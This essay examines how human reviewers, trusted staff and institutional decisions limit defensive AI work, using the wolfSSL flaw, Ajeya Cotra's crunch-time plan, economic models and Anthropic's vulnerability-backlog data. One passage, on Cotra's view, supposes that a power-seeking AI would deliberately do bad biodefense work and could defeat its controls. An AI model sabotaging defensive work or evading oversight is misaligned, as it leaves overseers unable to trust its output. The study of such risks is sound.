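# Human reviewers, trusted staff and decision-makers as limits on defensive AI labor

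## Defensive AI labor and the human inputs it needs

Defensive AI labor is work that AI systems do to reduce harm from dangerous capabilities. It includes finding software flaws before attackers do, designing vaccines and other medical countermeasures, and researching alignment, which means making AI systems reliably act as people intend. Several plans for managing advanced AI rely on a large amount of this labor. How much protection it provides depends partly on the steps that follow an AI system's share of a task, many of which still require people.

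### One software flaw, from discovery to installation

In March 2026 one of Anthropic's Claude AI models found a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source library that billions of devices use to secure their connections. When a device connects to a bank's website, it checks a digital certificate to confirm that the site is genuine. The flaw allowed attackers to forge these certificates, so a fake bank site could look legitimate, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

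Anthropic's public record of the finding, *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, dates the discovery to March 26. Before telling anyone outside the company, Anthropic's security team triaged the flaw, which means reproducing a reported problem, deciding whether it is real and ranking its severity. On the same day, the team sent a report with a proposed patch to wolfSSL's maintainers, the people who look after the project's code, and they acknowledged it that day. The maintainers then had to make sure that a fix removed the flaw without breaking anything else.

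The corrected version, wolfSSL 5.9.1, came out on April 8, 13 days after the report. In the release notes, reproduced in *wolfSSL 5.9.1 CVE and non-CVE fixes* (Solar Designer, 2026), wolfSSL rated the flaw critical, thanked Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic for the report and recommended that affected users update. The release also fixed 20 other catalogued vulnerabilities, seven of them reported by Calif, a security company working with Claude and Anthropic's researchers.

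A release protects a device only once the device runs it. wolfSSL is built into routers, industrial controllers and other equipment whose owners usually depend on the manufacturer for firmware updates. BeyondMachines' *wolfSSL Patches Critical Certificate Forgery Vulnerability Affecting Billions of Devices* warns that older or unsupported devices may never get an update, and advises their owners to isolate them from the internet. Anthropic published its own technical account on June 2, almost eight weeks after the release.

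The steps after discovery needed four human inputs. One is review capacity, the number of AI outputs that people can check to the required standard in a given time. Triage used some of it at Anthropic, and checking the fix used more at wolfSSL.

A domain expert is a person with the specialist knowledge to tell a correct output from one that is plausible but wrong. In this case, someone had to understand digital signatures well enough to confirm that a missing check allowed forgery.

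Trusted personnel are people whom an institution has vetted and allowed to handle secrets, dangerous tools or critical systems. Until April 8, anyone who read the report had instructions for attacking a large part of the internet. Governments formalize this trust through the security clearance, a decision that a person may see classified information, made after an investigation and an adjudication.

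Institutional decision capacity is the number of decisions of a given weight an organization can make and carry out in a given time. wolfSSL had to decide what to release and when, each device maker whether to build and ship an update, and many owners whether to install it.

| Step | What people had to do | Human input |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Choose the software to examine and control access to the results | Trusted personnel |
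| Triage | Reproduce the flaw and rank its severity | Review capacity, domain experts |
| Report | Pass attack details only to those able to fix the flaw | Trusted personnel |
| Fix | Check that the patch works and breaks nothing else | Review capacity, domain experts |
| Release | Approve and publish a new version | Institutional decision capacity |
| Installation | Build firmware updates, ship them and apply them | Institutional decision capacity |

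Economists would call each of these inputs a complement to AI labor, meaning that it makes AI labor more useful. A complement in short supply can become the bottleneck, the input or step that currently limits total output, so that adding more of anything else changes little. Anthropic (2026) reports on its public dashboard of AI-found vulnerabilities that human triage and review are already the bottleneck for flaws in open-source software.

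### Cotra's plan for crunch time

The wolfSSL case involved one flaw and a handful of organizations. The same problem arises on a much larger scale in a plan that Ajeya Cotra described in October 2025 to 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast. Cotra had led grantmaking in technical AI safety at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and has since joined METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

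Cotra expects AI systems to eventually do nearly all AI research. Ten or twenty years of progress might then take only one or two years, or even six months. She uses "crunch time" to mean the possibly short period between AI greatly speeding up AI research and AI becoming uncontrollably powerful. At the start of this period, AI systems would be extremely useful and perhaps not yet very dangerous.

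Cotra proposes moving as much AI labor as possible during that period from building better AI to protecting society from it. Some would go to alignment, so that each generation of systems helps people control the next. Some would go to cyberdefense, where AI would find and patch flaws in power grids and weapons systems before attackers could use similar AI to find them. Biodefense work would include detecting new pathogens, developing countermeasures and making protective equipment. She also wants AI to help with collective decision-making, from establishing facts to finding compromises that rival factions or countries could accept.

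All of this is compatible with slowing AI down. Cotra thinks of a pause as a matter of degree. Anywhere from none to all of the world's AI labor could go into further AI progress, and the rest would go into defensive work. If getting from automated AI research to vastly superhuman AI would take a year by default, she would prefer to stretch it to ten years or longer.

AI companies have adopted parts of the idea. Cotra finds from their published safety plans that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expect AI systems to do more and more of the safety work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on how the company's researchers use AI, lists alignment and defense among the reasons for building an automated AI researcher.

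The plan requires a window in which AI systems transform safety research while people can still control them, and people must be able to notice that window coming. Cotra says the window must last at least six months to a year, even without a drastic slowdown. If AI went from general competence to superintelligence within days or weeks, nobody would have time to redirect anything.

Defensive AI labor also depends on the order in which AI abilities arrive. AI systems might become brilliant at AI research while remaining poor at everything else. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, raised the possibility that a specialized model could design dangerous viruses before any model understands enough about medicine and society to work out the countermeasures. Cotra expects AI to do worse the further a task is from programming and machine-learning research, so policy design and negotiation may lag. She thinks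 developers could partly fix this during crunch time by directing automated AI research at the missing skills.

Cotra does not assume that AI systems will be aligned during crunch time, and she disagrees with Wiblin's suggestion that misalignment mainly threatens alignment research. A system that wanted to take power would also have a motive to do bad work on biodefense, because good defenses would make its takeover harder. So someone or something has to check the output in every field. Having people check everything slows the work down, but if they stop checking, they may give the AI systems the power to take over.

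Cotra's best guess is that if the plan fails, it will be because AI companies never make the big redirection. Competitors will be pressing them, and a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable workers might assign only 100 of them to safety. Wiblin, summarizing the conversation, notes that no company has committed to assigning a particular share of its AI labor to safety. Cotra considers it less likely, though plausible, that misaligned systems would defeat the controls on them and help only with further AI research.

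Cotra worries most about how much AI labor reaches defense. A separate question is how much that labor would achieve if the companies kept their word. She touches on this when she notes that an AI system could draft an excellent agreement between the United States and China, but people from both countries would probably still have to meet, discuss it and ratify it. She has a similar concern about her former employer, where a grant could need approval from up to four layers of staff.

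### What AI agents can do in December 2026

When she gave the interview, Cotra expected that in the early 2030s AI would outperform the best human experts at every task they can do remotely on a computer. A few months later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her January forecasts of AI's software engineering ability for the year already felt much too conservative.

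The supply of AI labor can grow quickly, as it did in OpenAI's research organization in 2026. Before June, the total running time of the organization's AI agents was below the total working time of its people. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. These figures measure running time, and an agent may produce much more or much less in a day than a person does. The company also said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

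Success rates have risen as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates that agents working unaided completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development.

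The change is starker in security, where the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported the first model to break all the way through a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run. That network had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models worked without human help and with their cyber safeguards switched off, and the median cost for the newer model was $168. Defenders can use the same skill to find weaknesses before attackers do.

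At such prices, the number of AI workers may soon stop limiting defense, but people are still involved in the work. Over six months at OpenAI, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully involved at least one human intervention. People there still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

### The argument in four premises

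The case for doubting a late surge of defensive AI labor runs as follows.

1. Defensive results require human steps.
2. The people and institutions that perform those steps are few, and adding more is slow.
3. AI cannot safely replace them soon enough.
4. The useful window may be shorter than the time it takes to add them.

If all four hold, AI labor that arrives late is worth less than its quantity suggests, and early investment in human capacity is worth more.

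*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes a broader economic version of this argument. It models the arrival of artificial general intelligence in terms of the cost of automating a task, which falls exponentially, and the cost of verifying the result, which human biology keeps from falling as fast. In this model, growth becomes limited by "human verification bandwidth", the capacity to validate work, audit it and take responsibility for it.

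The first premise is easy to illustrate but harder to generalize. Some human steps in the wolfSSL case required authority, since only the project's maintainers could publish an official release. Others were closer to habit, such as a device owner's decision to install an update, which a manufacturer can eliminate by making updates automatic. How far the premise holds in a given field depends on how many of the field's human steps could be removed.

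The human inputs differ in how scarce the people are and how quickly their number can grow. Hiring another company to review bug reports may take much less time than training a virologist or getting an intelligence analyst a security clearance.

The third premise probably divides informed people most. Cotra herself thinks that if progress becomes extremely fast, AI systems must be doing most of the management, approval and review, because people could not keep up. She wants companies to disclose what fraction of their code changes AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. There is already some evidence that AI is replacing people. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments saw attendance fall during 2026 as agents took over the work, and one team stopped holding them. However, researchers can usually tell that advice about a broken experiment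 was bad because the experiment still fails, while they may not discover until much later that a new model was wrongly judged safe. The premise is only that AI cannot *safely* replace people in time, so evidence that AI systems already produce many reviews and approvals does not necessarily refute it.

The fourth premise depends on lead time, the delay between deciding to add capacity and having it in use. Suppose crunch time lasts 12 months and new reviewers need nine months of recruitment and training. A defender who starts hiring on the first day gets three months of work from them. If the lead time were 14 months, the defender would get none, whatever the budget. If governments and companies stretched the transition to ten years, as Cotra would like, a nine-month delay would matter little.

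Even if all four premises hold, a late surge could still be very valuable, because the conclusion is only that it would be worth less than its size suggests. The claim about early investment also requires separate support, showing that money spent now will produce reviewers, experts, trusted staff and faster institutions that are still useful when crunch time begins. Human inputs may not be the first to run short. OpenAI names computing power as another constraint on research, which may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. If defenders run out of chips or laboratory time before they run out of reviewers, extra reviewers will add little.

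## Why extra AI labor loses value when human inputs are fixed

If defensive results require human steps, the value of extra AI labor depends on how it combines with human work. Economists and computer scientists have standard models for this, and the simplest represents defense as a pipeline.

### A pipeline with one slow stage

Suppose AI systems find 1,000 software flaws a week. A security team can triage 100 of them, the software's maintainers can check fixes for 40, and release managers can ship 60. Users get 40 fixes a week, because a pipeline's output equals the capacity of its slowest stage:

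Output = min(discovery, triage, fixing, release)

Doubling discovery would leave output at 40 and lengthen the queue for triage, which already grows by 900 flaws a week. Doubling the triage team would not raise output either. Twice as many maintainers would raise output to 60, and release would then become the bottleneck. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about programming, where producing more patches with AI agents does not increase review capacity.

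Economists call production Leontief when every unit of output needs a set amount of each input, so a surplus of one input cannot make up for a shortage of another. This model slightly understates the value of finding more software flaws, because some flaws are much more dangerous than others. If AI finds 1,000 flaws and the triage team can pick out the worst 100 from short summaries, the 40 that maintainers fix will matter more than if AI had found only 100.

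### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl published an argument about how much faster a program can run when extra processors speed up only part of it. The same arithmetic applies to a job that people and AI share. If human steps take a fraction h of the original time, and AI makes the rest s times faster, then

Speedup = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose human steps take 20 hours of a 100-hour job. If AI does the other 80 hours of work 100 times faster, that work takes 48 minutes and the whole job takes 20.8 hours, which is about 4.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not make the job more than 5 times faster, because the 20 human hours would remain. Speeding up the AI's part by 1,000 times instead of 100 would save another 43 minutes, while halving the time human steps take would save 10 hours.

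The gain is smaller still when AI speeds up only a small part of the job. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from chip design. If engineers spend 20% of their time producing candidate designs, an AI system that does this 20 times faster makes the whole process only 1.235 times faster. In *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), the part that does not speed up is the share of a task new enough to need human thought.

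Teams of only AI agents have a similar problem, because some subtasks must wait for others. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports experiments in which larger teams gained almost nothing on highly sequential tasks. Even on highly parallel tasks, the speedup stayed well below the limit set by Amdahl's law.

Amdahl's formula assumes that the steps happen one after another. But a maintainer can test one patch while AI prepares the next, which saves time. Faster AI may save no time if its output was already waiting for a scheduled review.

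The formula also assumes a fixed amount of work. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with faster machines often take on bigger problems. In the example, 80 hours of AI time could do what used to take 8,000 hours. If the human steps still took 20 hours, the team would get about 80 times as much done in the same 100 hours, rather than 4.8 times.

The difference between 4.8 and 80 comes from whether human work grows with the amount of AI work. Choosing which kinds of software to scan may take a day whether AI scans ten programs or a thousand, but checking patches one by one takes longer with each additional patch.

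### How easily AI can replace people

A more general model allows AI labor to replace some human work, with a number that sets how easily it does so. Economists write it as

Y = [aA^r + (1 − a)H^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is output, A is AI labor, H is human input and a is the weight on AI labor. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), measures how easily one input can replace the other. A fixed amount of human input caps total output if this elasticity is below 1, but not if it is 1 or more.

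Both earlier models are special cases of this formula. As the elasticity approaches 0, output approaches the smaller of A and H, as in the pipeline. When the elasticity is 0.5 and H is 1, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, where 1 − a is the share of time that human steps take.

If AI and human input have equal weight (a = 0.5) and both start at one unit, output is 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula simplifies to 2A/(A + 1). Raising AI labor from 1 to 100 then lifts output to about 1.98, and no amount of AI labor can lift it above 2. At an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5, and the same increase lifts output to about 30.

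| Elasticity | Output with A = 100, H = 1 | After doubling AI labor | After doubling human input | Ceiling with H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.99 | 3.92 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 14.1 | 14.1 | None |
| 2 | 30.3 | 57.3 | 32.6 | None |

Much of the disagreement about a late surge of AI labor is about which elasticity of substitution between AI labor and human input is closest to the truth. At an elasticity of 0.5, a defender who already has plenty of AI labor gains 0.5% by doubling that labor and 98% by doubling human input. At an elasticity of 2, doubling AI labor adds far more than doubling human input.

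### Estimates of the elasticity

Economists have estimated or assumed values from about 0 to 2.6, but none of these values is for AI labor paired with the reviewers, experts and officials that defense needs.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use an elasticity of 0.3 between different tasks in the US economy. They call tasks "weak links" because output can be no larger than the scarcest task allows. Part of their evidence comes from studies of how easily machines replace workers, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. They also note that computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Economists would expect this if computing power were a poor substitute for everything else. In the example above, an elasticity of 0.3 would cap output at about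 1.35.

For research tasks, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a central value of 0.61, with a range of 0 to 0.83. It notes that other models of AI-driven growth use 0.5 to 0.67. The central value would put the ceiling at about 3.

*AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026) estimates the elasticity of substitution between AI and a combination of skilled workers and equipment at about 0.89. At that value, 100 units of AI labor in the example would raise output to about 7, with a ceiling near 270. An elasticity below 1 therefore guarantees a ceiling, but the ceiling may be too high to matter. The paper measures AI by the stock of specialized chips, which was still a small part of US capital in 2024, so the estimate may not apply to large numbers of capable AI agents.

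The estimated elasticity can also depend on how researchers define the scarce input. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied computing power and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58 when they treated raw computing power as the input, but about zero when they counted the experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models. Researchers can find ways to get more out of a given amount of computing power, but they may still have to test ideas at full scale. With only 27 observations and rough data on research computing, Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right.

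In defense, too, the elasticity of substitution depends on how the scarce human input is defined. If it is hours of review, AI may substitute for it fairly easily, because it can help a reviewer get through more patches in an hour. If it is a health agency's authority to approve a vaccine, the elasticity could be close to zero.

Some forecasts of very fast progress assume a higher elasticity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines thinking work and other research inputs with an elasticity of 1. It gives thinking work an exponent of 0.7 because labor makes up about 70% of US research spending. A hundredfold increase in thinking work would then produce about 25 times as much research effort, and further increases would keep raising it without limit. Labor's share of spending is a reasonable guide to the effect of small changes, but it is weak evidence about what happens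 when one input grows a hundredfold and the others do not.

### The model of Catalini, Hui and Wu

Catalini and colleagues focus on one human input, checking. They line up all the tasks in an economy from easiest to hardest for AI and give each task two costs:

Cost to automate = difficulty / (computing power × knowledge)

Cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience

The feedback delay is the time before a mistake becomes apparent. It can be milliseconds for an error in computer code or years for a venture capital investment. A long delay makes checking burdensome even when the inspection is short, because someone has to remain accountable for the result until it is clear whether it was right.

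Companies use AI for a task when automating it costs less than a worker's wage. They can afford to check the result when verification costs less than a set budget. These two conditions divide work into four zones.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

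The "verifiable share" is the proportion of tasks in the Safe Industrial Zone. The "measurability gap" is the proportion of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the proportion that people can afford to verify.

Of 100 hypothetical tasks, AI can do 40 cheaply, people can afford to verify 50, and 30 meet both conditions. Subtracting the second share from the first gives a gap of −10 percentage points, yet AI can already do 10 tasks cheaply that nobody can afford to check. If more computing power lets AI do all 100 cheaply, the number that meet both conditions rises from 30 to 50 and stops there. The other 50 are in the Runaway Risk Zone, where companies have a reason to use AI without checking its work.

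Catalini and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally in their model. As computing power grows, AI can eventually do every task cheaply, but the verifiable share can never exceed the share of tasks that people can afford to verify.

The paper assumes that human biology limits verification, but does not prove it. Its model includes computing power in the first cost but not in the second, the cost to verify. Better tools or more training can therefore lower the cost to verify, but more computing power alone cannot. The paper also considers having AI do the checking, but dismisses this as a source of false confidence because the checker may share the first system's blind spots.

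Their definitions also make the conclusion harder to refute. Once a machine can perform a check, as with an automated software test, they count it as ordinary work, so human verification includes only the checks that machines cannot yet do. How many such checks remain has to be judged field by field, and they give mathematical proofs and protein folding as cases where AI's results are easy to verify.

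Catalini and colleagues write that economic value will be "strictly capped by society's verification bandwidth", but their core equations do not imply this. Verified AI labor equals the verifiable share multiplied by total AI labor, so at a constant share of 50%, doubling AI labor doubles the verified amount with no extra reviewers. They then combine verified labor with human judgment at an elasticity of substitution of 1, which they chose to keep the mathematics manageable and which puts no ceiling on output. A cap requires the further claim, which they make in a later discussion, that people cannot keep up with the volume, so the verifiable share falls as AI labor grows. This is plausible for patches that need individual review, but it assumes that human review is a bottleneck instead of deriving it from the model.

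### Higher pay could bring in more reviewers

The core model also treats wages and verification budgets as given. In a real shortage, reviewers' pay should rise and attract more people, some of whom may already be on staff. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models jobs in which poor work on one task spoils the rest. When machines take over some tasks, workers spend the time they save on the remaining tasks, which become more valuable. For example, a programmer who no longer writes much code can spend more time reviewing it.

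A few extra people could make a large difference if they are assigned to tasks with very few workers. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) find in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* that productivity is especially sensitive to these tasks.

Moving existing staff into review helps only until they spend all their time on it, and new staff take time to hire and train. Pay may also not reflect how much society needs the work. Catalini and colleagues point out that a company pays the full cost of checking its AI systems, while part of the benefit goes to others who learn from the results or avoid harm. Companies therefore check less than would be best for society, unless the law makes them pay for the damage their systems cause. If experts' pay rises faster than their speed, each check also becomes more expensive.

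### Reorganized work could need fewer checks

Defenders could also redesign the work so that people check less often. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) assume that a job needs every one of its steps, but that AI can perform several in a row, with a person checking only the final result. For example, AI could find data, analyze it and draft a report, and a data scientist would check only the report. Adding another step to the chain requires no additional check, though it makes failure more likely.

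Suppose a job has five steps and each check takes a person 10 minutes. If AI succeeds at each step 95% of the time, checking every step and having AI redo the failures takes about 53 minutes of the person's time on average. If the person checks only at the end and has AI redo the whole job when it fails, checking takes about 13 minutes on average, because all five steps succeed 77% of the time. But if AI succeeds at each step only half the time, the whole job succeeds on average once in 32 attempts. Checking only at the end then takes more than five hours on average, compared with 100 minutes for checking every step.

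So better AI may change little until it is reliable enough for long chains of tasks, and then save a lot of human time at once. *Workflows and Automation* reaches a similar conclusion from the observation that workers often learn from one task how to do a related one. Automating the first few tasks in a group may therefore add little output, while automating the rest adds more. This makes small gains from AI today weak evidence that later gains will be small.

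Demirer and colleagues find signs of chaining in data on how people use AI. AI tends to perform neighboring steps, and people are more likely to give AI a step when it also performs the adjacent ones.

Chaining works only if the final check reveals mistakes made earlier. A test can show that a patch stops a known attack, but it may miss a new weakness the patch introduced. Redesigning jobs also takes time. In Demirer and colleagues' model, companies can redraw the boundaries between jobs only in the long run, and defenders may not have that much time.

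### The elasticity could rise

Past automation suggests that bottlenecks do not last forever. Jones and Tonetti point out that machines can replace labor more easily when companies are free to automate new tasks. They calculate that US productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would have been 87% lower if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950. Most of the benefit came from moving more tasks to rapidly improving machines, rather than from using better machines for tasks that were already automated.

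*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) argues that Jones and Tonetti still underestimate AI. In their model, new ideas improve productivity across all tasks, whereas real companies have strong reasons to aim innovation at the tasks that hold everything else back. Companies could also invest directly in "digital workers", which can multiply much faster than people. The economist Pascual Restrepo goes further. In his model, as Catalini and colleagues describe it, AI eventually performs every task that growth depends on, and computing power then adds to output without more human labor.

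Jones and Tonetti would reply that the last few tasks matter most. In their simulations, growth becomes explosive only after machines take over the final weak links. Even if AI makes the whole economy behave like the fast-automating computer industry, that does not happen until around 2060. This date is based on decades of past data, so it is a weak guide to AI systems that improve within months. But the arithmetic does not depend on the date. In the 100-hour job, halving the human work still leaves 10 hours that faster AI cannot shorten.

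In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits while making its dangers arrive sooner. A defender may need every link in a chain to work, but an attacker can do great damage by breaking one. An AI that is superhuman only at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system long before AI has automated enough other work to speed up economic growth.

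## Human reviewers and the backlog of AI-found software flaws

Software security offers the best evidence so far on whether people limit defensive AI labor, because AI already finds flaws in bulk and Anthropic publishes what happens to many of them afterwards. The human input that matters most here is review capacity, which comes down to hours of competent checking:

Reviews per week = reviewers × weekly hours each / hours per review

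Five engineers who each spend 20 hours a week on reports, at four hours a report, can check 25 a week.

Most of this checking requires no rare knowledge. A trained security engineer can reproduce a crash in an unfamiliar program without a security clearance or the authority to publish a fix. A defender with money should therefore find review capacity easier to buy than the other human inputs, but it can still cost far more than the AI. In the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer software curl, quotes an estimate from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at 30 minutes each would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, excluding the cost of any fixes.

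### From an AI finding to a patch

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. It gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from the public because it lacked strong enough safeguards against misuse. These partners use the model to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure only this open-source work, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products quietly.

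An open-source flaw normally goes through these steps:

1. Claude examines a project's code and adds each suspected flaw to a list of candidates.
2. One of six outside security firms triages the flaw.
3. The reviewers check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed report.
4. The project's maintainers receive the report privately, often with a proposed patch.
5. The maintainers make their own assessment, then write or adapt a patch, test it and release it.
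6. Anthropic publishes the details.

Steps 4 to 6 follow coordinated disclosure, in which the finder keeps a flaw secret for a fixed time, usually 90 days, so that maintainers can fix it before attackers learn of it. If a patch comes out sooner, the finder waits about 45 more days before publishing to give users time to update.

Anthropic will shorten these periods for flaws it reports from January 1, 2027. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* will give maintainers 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, with a possible 14-day extension if they are making progress.

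Some maintainers ask for Claude's findings as they are, so Anthropic sends many reports directly to them instead of through the outside firms. Those maintainers then have to do the triage themselves.

### The counts in May and November

By May 22, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the flaws with those ratings. They found that 90.6% were real, but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical.

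Anthropic reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, close to the 13 days wolfSSL needed. That average presumably covers only the 75 flaws that maintainers had already patched, out of 530 serious ones reported to them. Several maintainers said they were badly short of time, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed longer to design patches.

The table below covers flaws of every severity. The May counts come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* and Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, which separates the reviewed reports from the direct ones. The November counts come from Anthropic's dashboard.

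| Stage | May 22 | Share | November 2 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 8.3% of candidates | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 90.8% of reviewed | 6,009 | 94.2% of reviewed |
| Reported after review | 467 | 27% of confirmed | 1,862 | 31% of confirmed |
| Reported directly | 1,129 | | 3,225 | |
| All reports | 1,596 | | 5,087 | |
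| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 91% of reports | 3,635 | 71% of reports |
| Patched | 97 | 6% of reports | 629 | 12% of reports |

A flaw can skip some of these stages. Direct reports go from the first row to the maintainers without review, and they made up 63% of all reports in November. Maintainers can also patch a flaw without acknowledging the report. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, before triage. Dividing 629 patches by 37,966 candidates gives 1.7%, but this is not a success rate, because many candidates are recent and nobody has looked at most of them.

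The May and November figures are not fully comparable either. Anthropic attributed the May candidates to Mythos Preview, while the November total includes findings from other Claude models. In November Anthropic also stopped counting many reports that repeated its own earlier findings, so its totals for reports and acknowledgments fell below October's.

### Where the flaws pile up

The number of flaws that people have verified fits Anthropic's view that human triage and review are the bottleneck. Between May and November, the dashboard gained about 640 candidates a week, while the outside firms reviewed about 190. By November, the firms had yet to review 31,590 candidates. At the same pace, they would need more than three years to review them all, even if Claude found nothing new. In June, Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, estimated that clearing the backlog at that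 time would take 2.4 years.

The tighter limit on how many flaws get fixed seems to come after review, in reporting and patching. Anthropic's reports grew by about 150 a week and known patches by only 23. The outside firms had also confirmed far more flaws than Anthropic had passed on. The difference between confirmed flaws and reviewed reports grew from 1,259 in May to 4,147 by November. Some of these flaws need no report, because they duplicate known flaws or someone has already fixed them. But Anthropic says it has not yet reported many confirmed flaws for lack of capacity, and it promises in its disclosure policy to match the pace of reports to what maintainers can handle.

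If Anthropic had doubled the number of outside reviewers in the summer and changed nothing else, many of the additional flaws they confirmed would probably have joined those still waiting to be reported. More reviewers could still help by picking out the most dangerous flaws sooner, removing duplicates and writing reports that take maintainers less time to check.

Maintainers already seem to prioritize the dangerous flaws. By May they had patched 14% of the high- and critical-severity flaws reported to them, but only about 2% of the others. A count of all unpatched flaws therefore overstates the remaining danger.

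### Deadlines and missing patches

Anthropic gave two other reasons for the low number of patches in May. Most reports were still early in the 90-day window, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to scan for those patches with Claude.

The window explained much of the shortfall in May but explains less of it now. By November 2, more than five months had passed since the first 1,596 reports. Even if all 629 known patches fixed flaws from those reports, they would cover only 39% of them. The maximum share could be higher, because some of the early reports may since have turned out to be duplicates.

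Anthropic's public records miss some fixes. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity counts 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, compared with 230 on Anthropic's dashboard. But the real number of patches would have to be about four times the known number for half of the November reports to have led to patches.

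VulnCheck is more critical of the program. Anthropic's ledger, a public list of coded entries for individual findings, marked 217 as fixed in November, which VulnCheck notes is only 15 more than in September, while total findings rose by nearly 12,000. The 217 is a narrower count than the dashboard's 629 patches, and KIberblick concludes that part of VulnCheck's criticism depends on a reading that Anthropic's numbers do not support.

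VulnCheck also cites a jump in duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, as a sign that other people find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, but Anthropic's ledger uses "duplicate" for a finding that repeats another of its own. Anthropic generally withdraws findings of flaws that someone else had already reported, and in November the ledger listed 419 withdrawals for all reasons. Delay does still give others time to find the same flaws. In June, Garrity noticed that several patches were older than Anthropic's reports of the same flaws, and that the security company AISLE had found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it.

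A better reason to doubt the size of the backlog is that many of the flaws may not matter much. Anthropic's 94.2% figure includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the faulty code seldom runs. VulnCheck knows of attackers using only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or maintainers may have fixed them in time.

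### The work that reports make for curl

Programs on billions of devices use curl to transfer data. In September 2025, its security team of seven experienced maintainers received three or four reports a week. According to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, assessing a report took between a few hours and several days and usually involved more than one maintainer.

Poor AI output was the main problem at first. People sent in reports about functions that did not exist and crashes that did not happen, and in February 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reported flaws. The reports then became much better, but this did not reduce the work. Stenberg says better reports take longer to assess. A maintainer can quickly dismiss an invented function, but has to think hard about whether a real bug could let an attacker do harm. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually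 quick, so much of the delay before a patch at curl comes from review.

By early October, curl had a record 24 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 9, 2026*. Later that month, about 10 new reports arrived each day for several days, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* described spending most of a week sorting through them. If that rate continued and each report took only four hours to handle, the work would take 280 hours a week, or seven people working full time.

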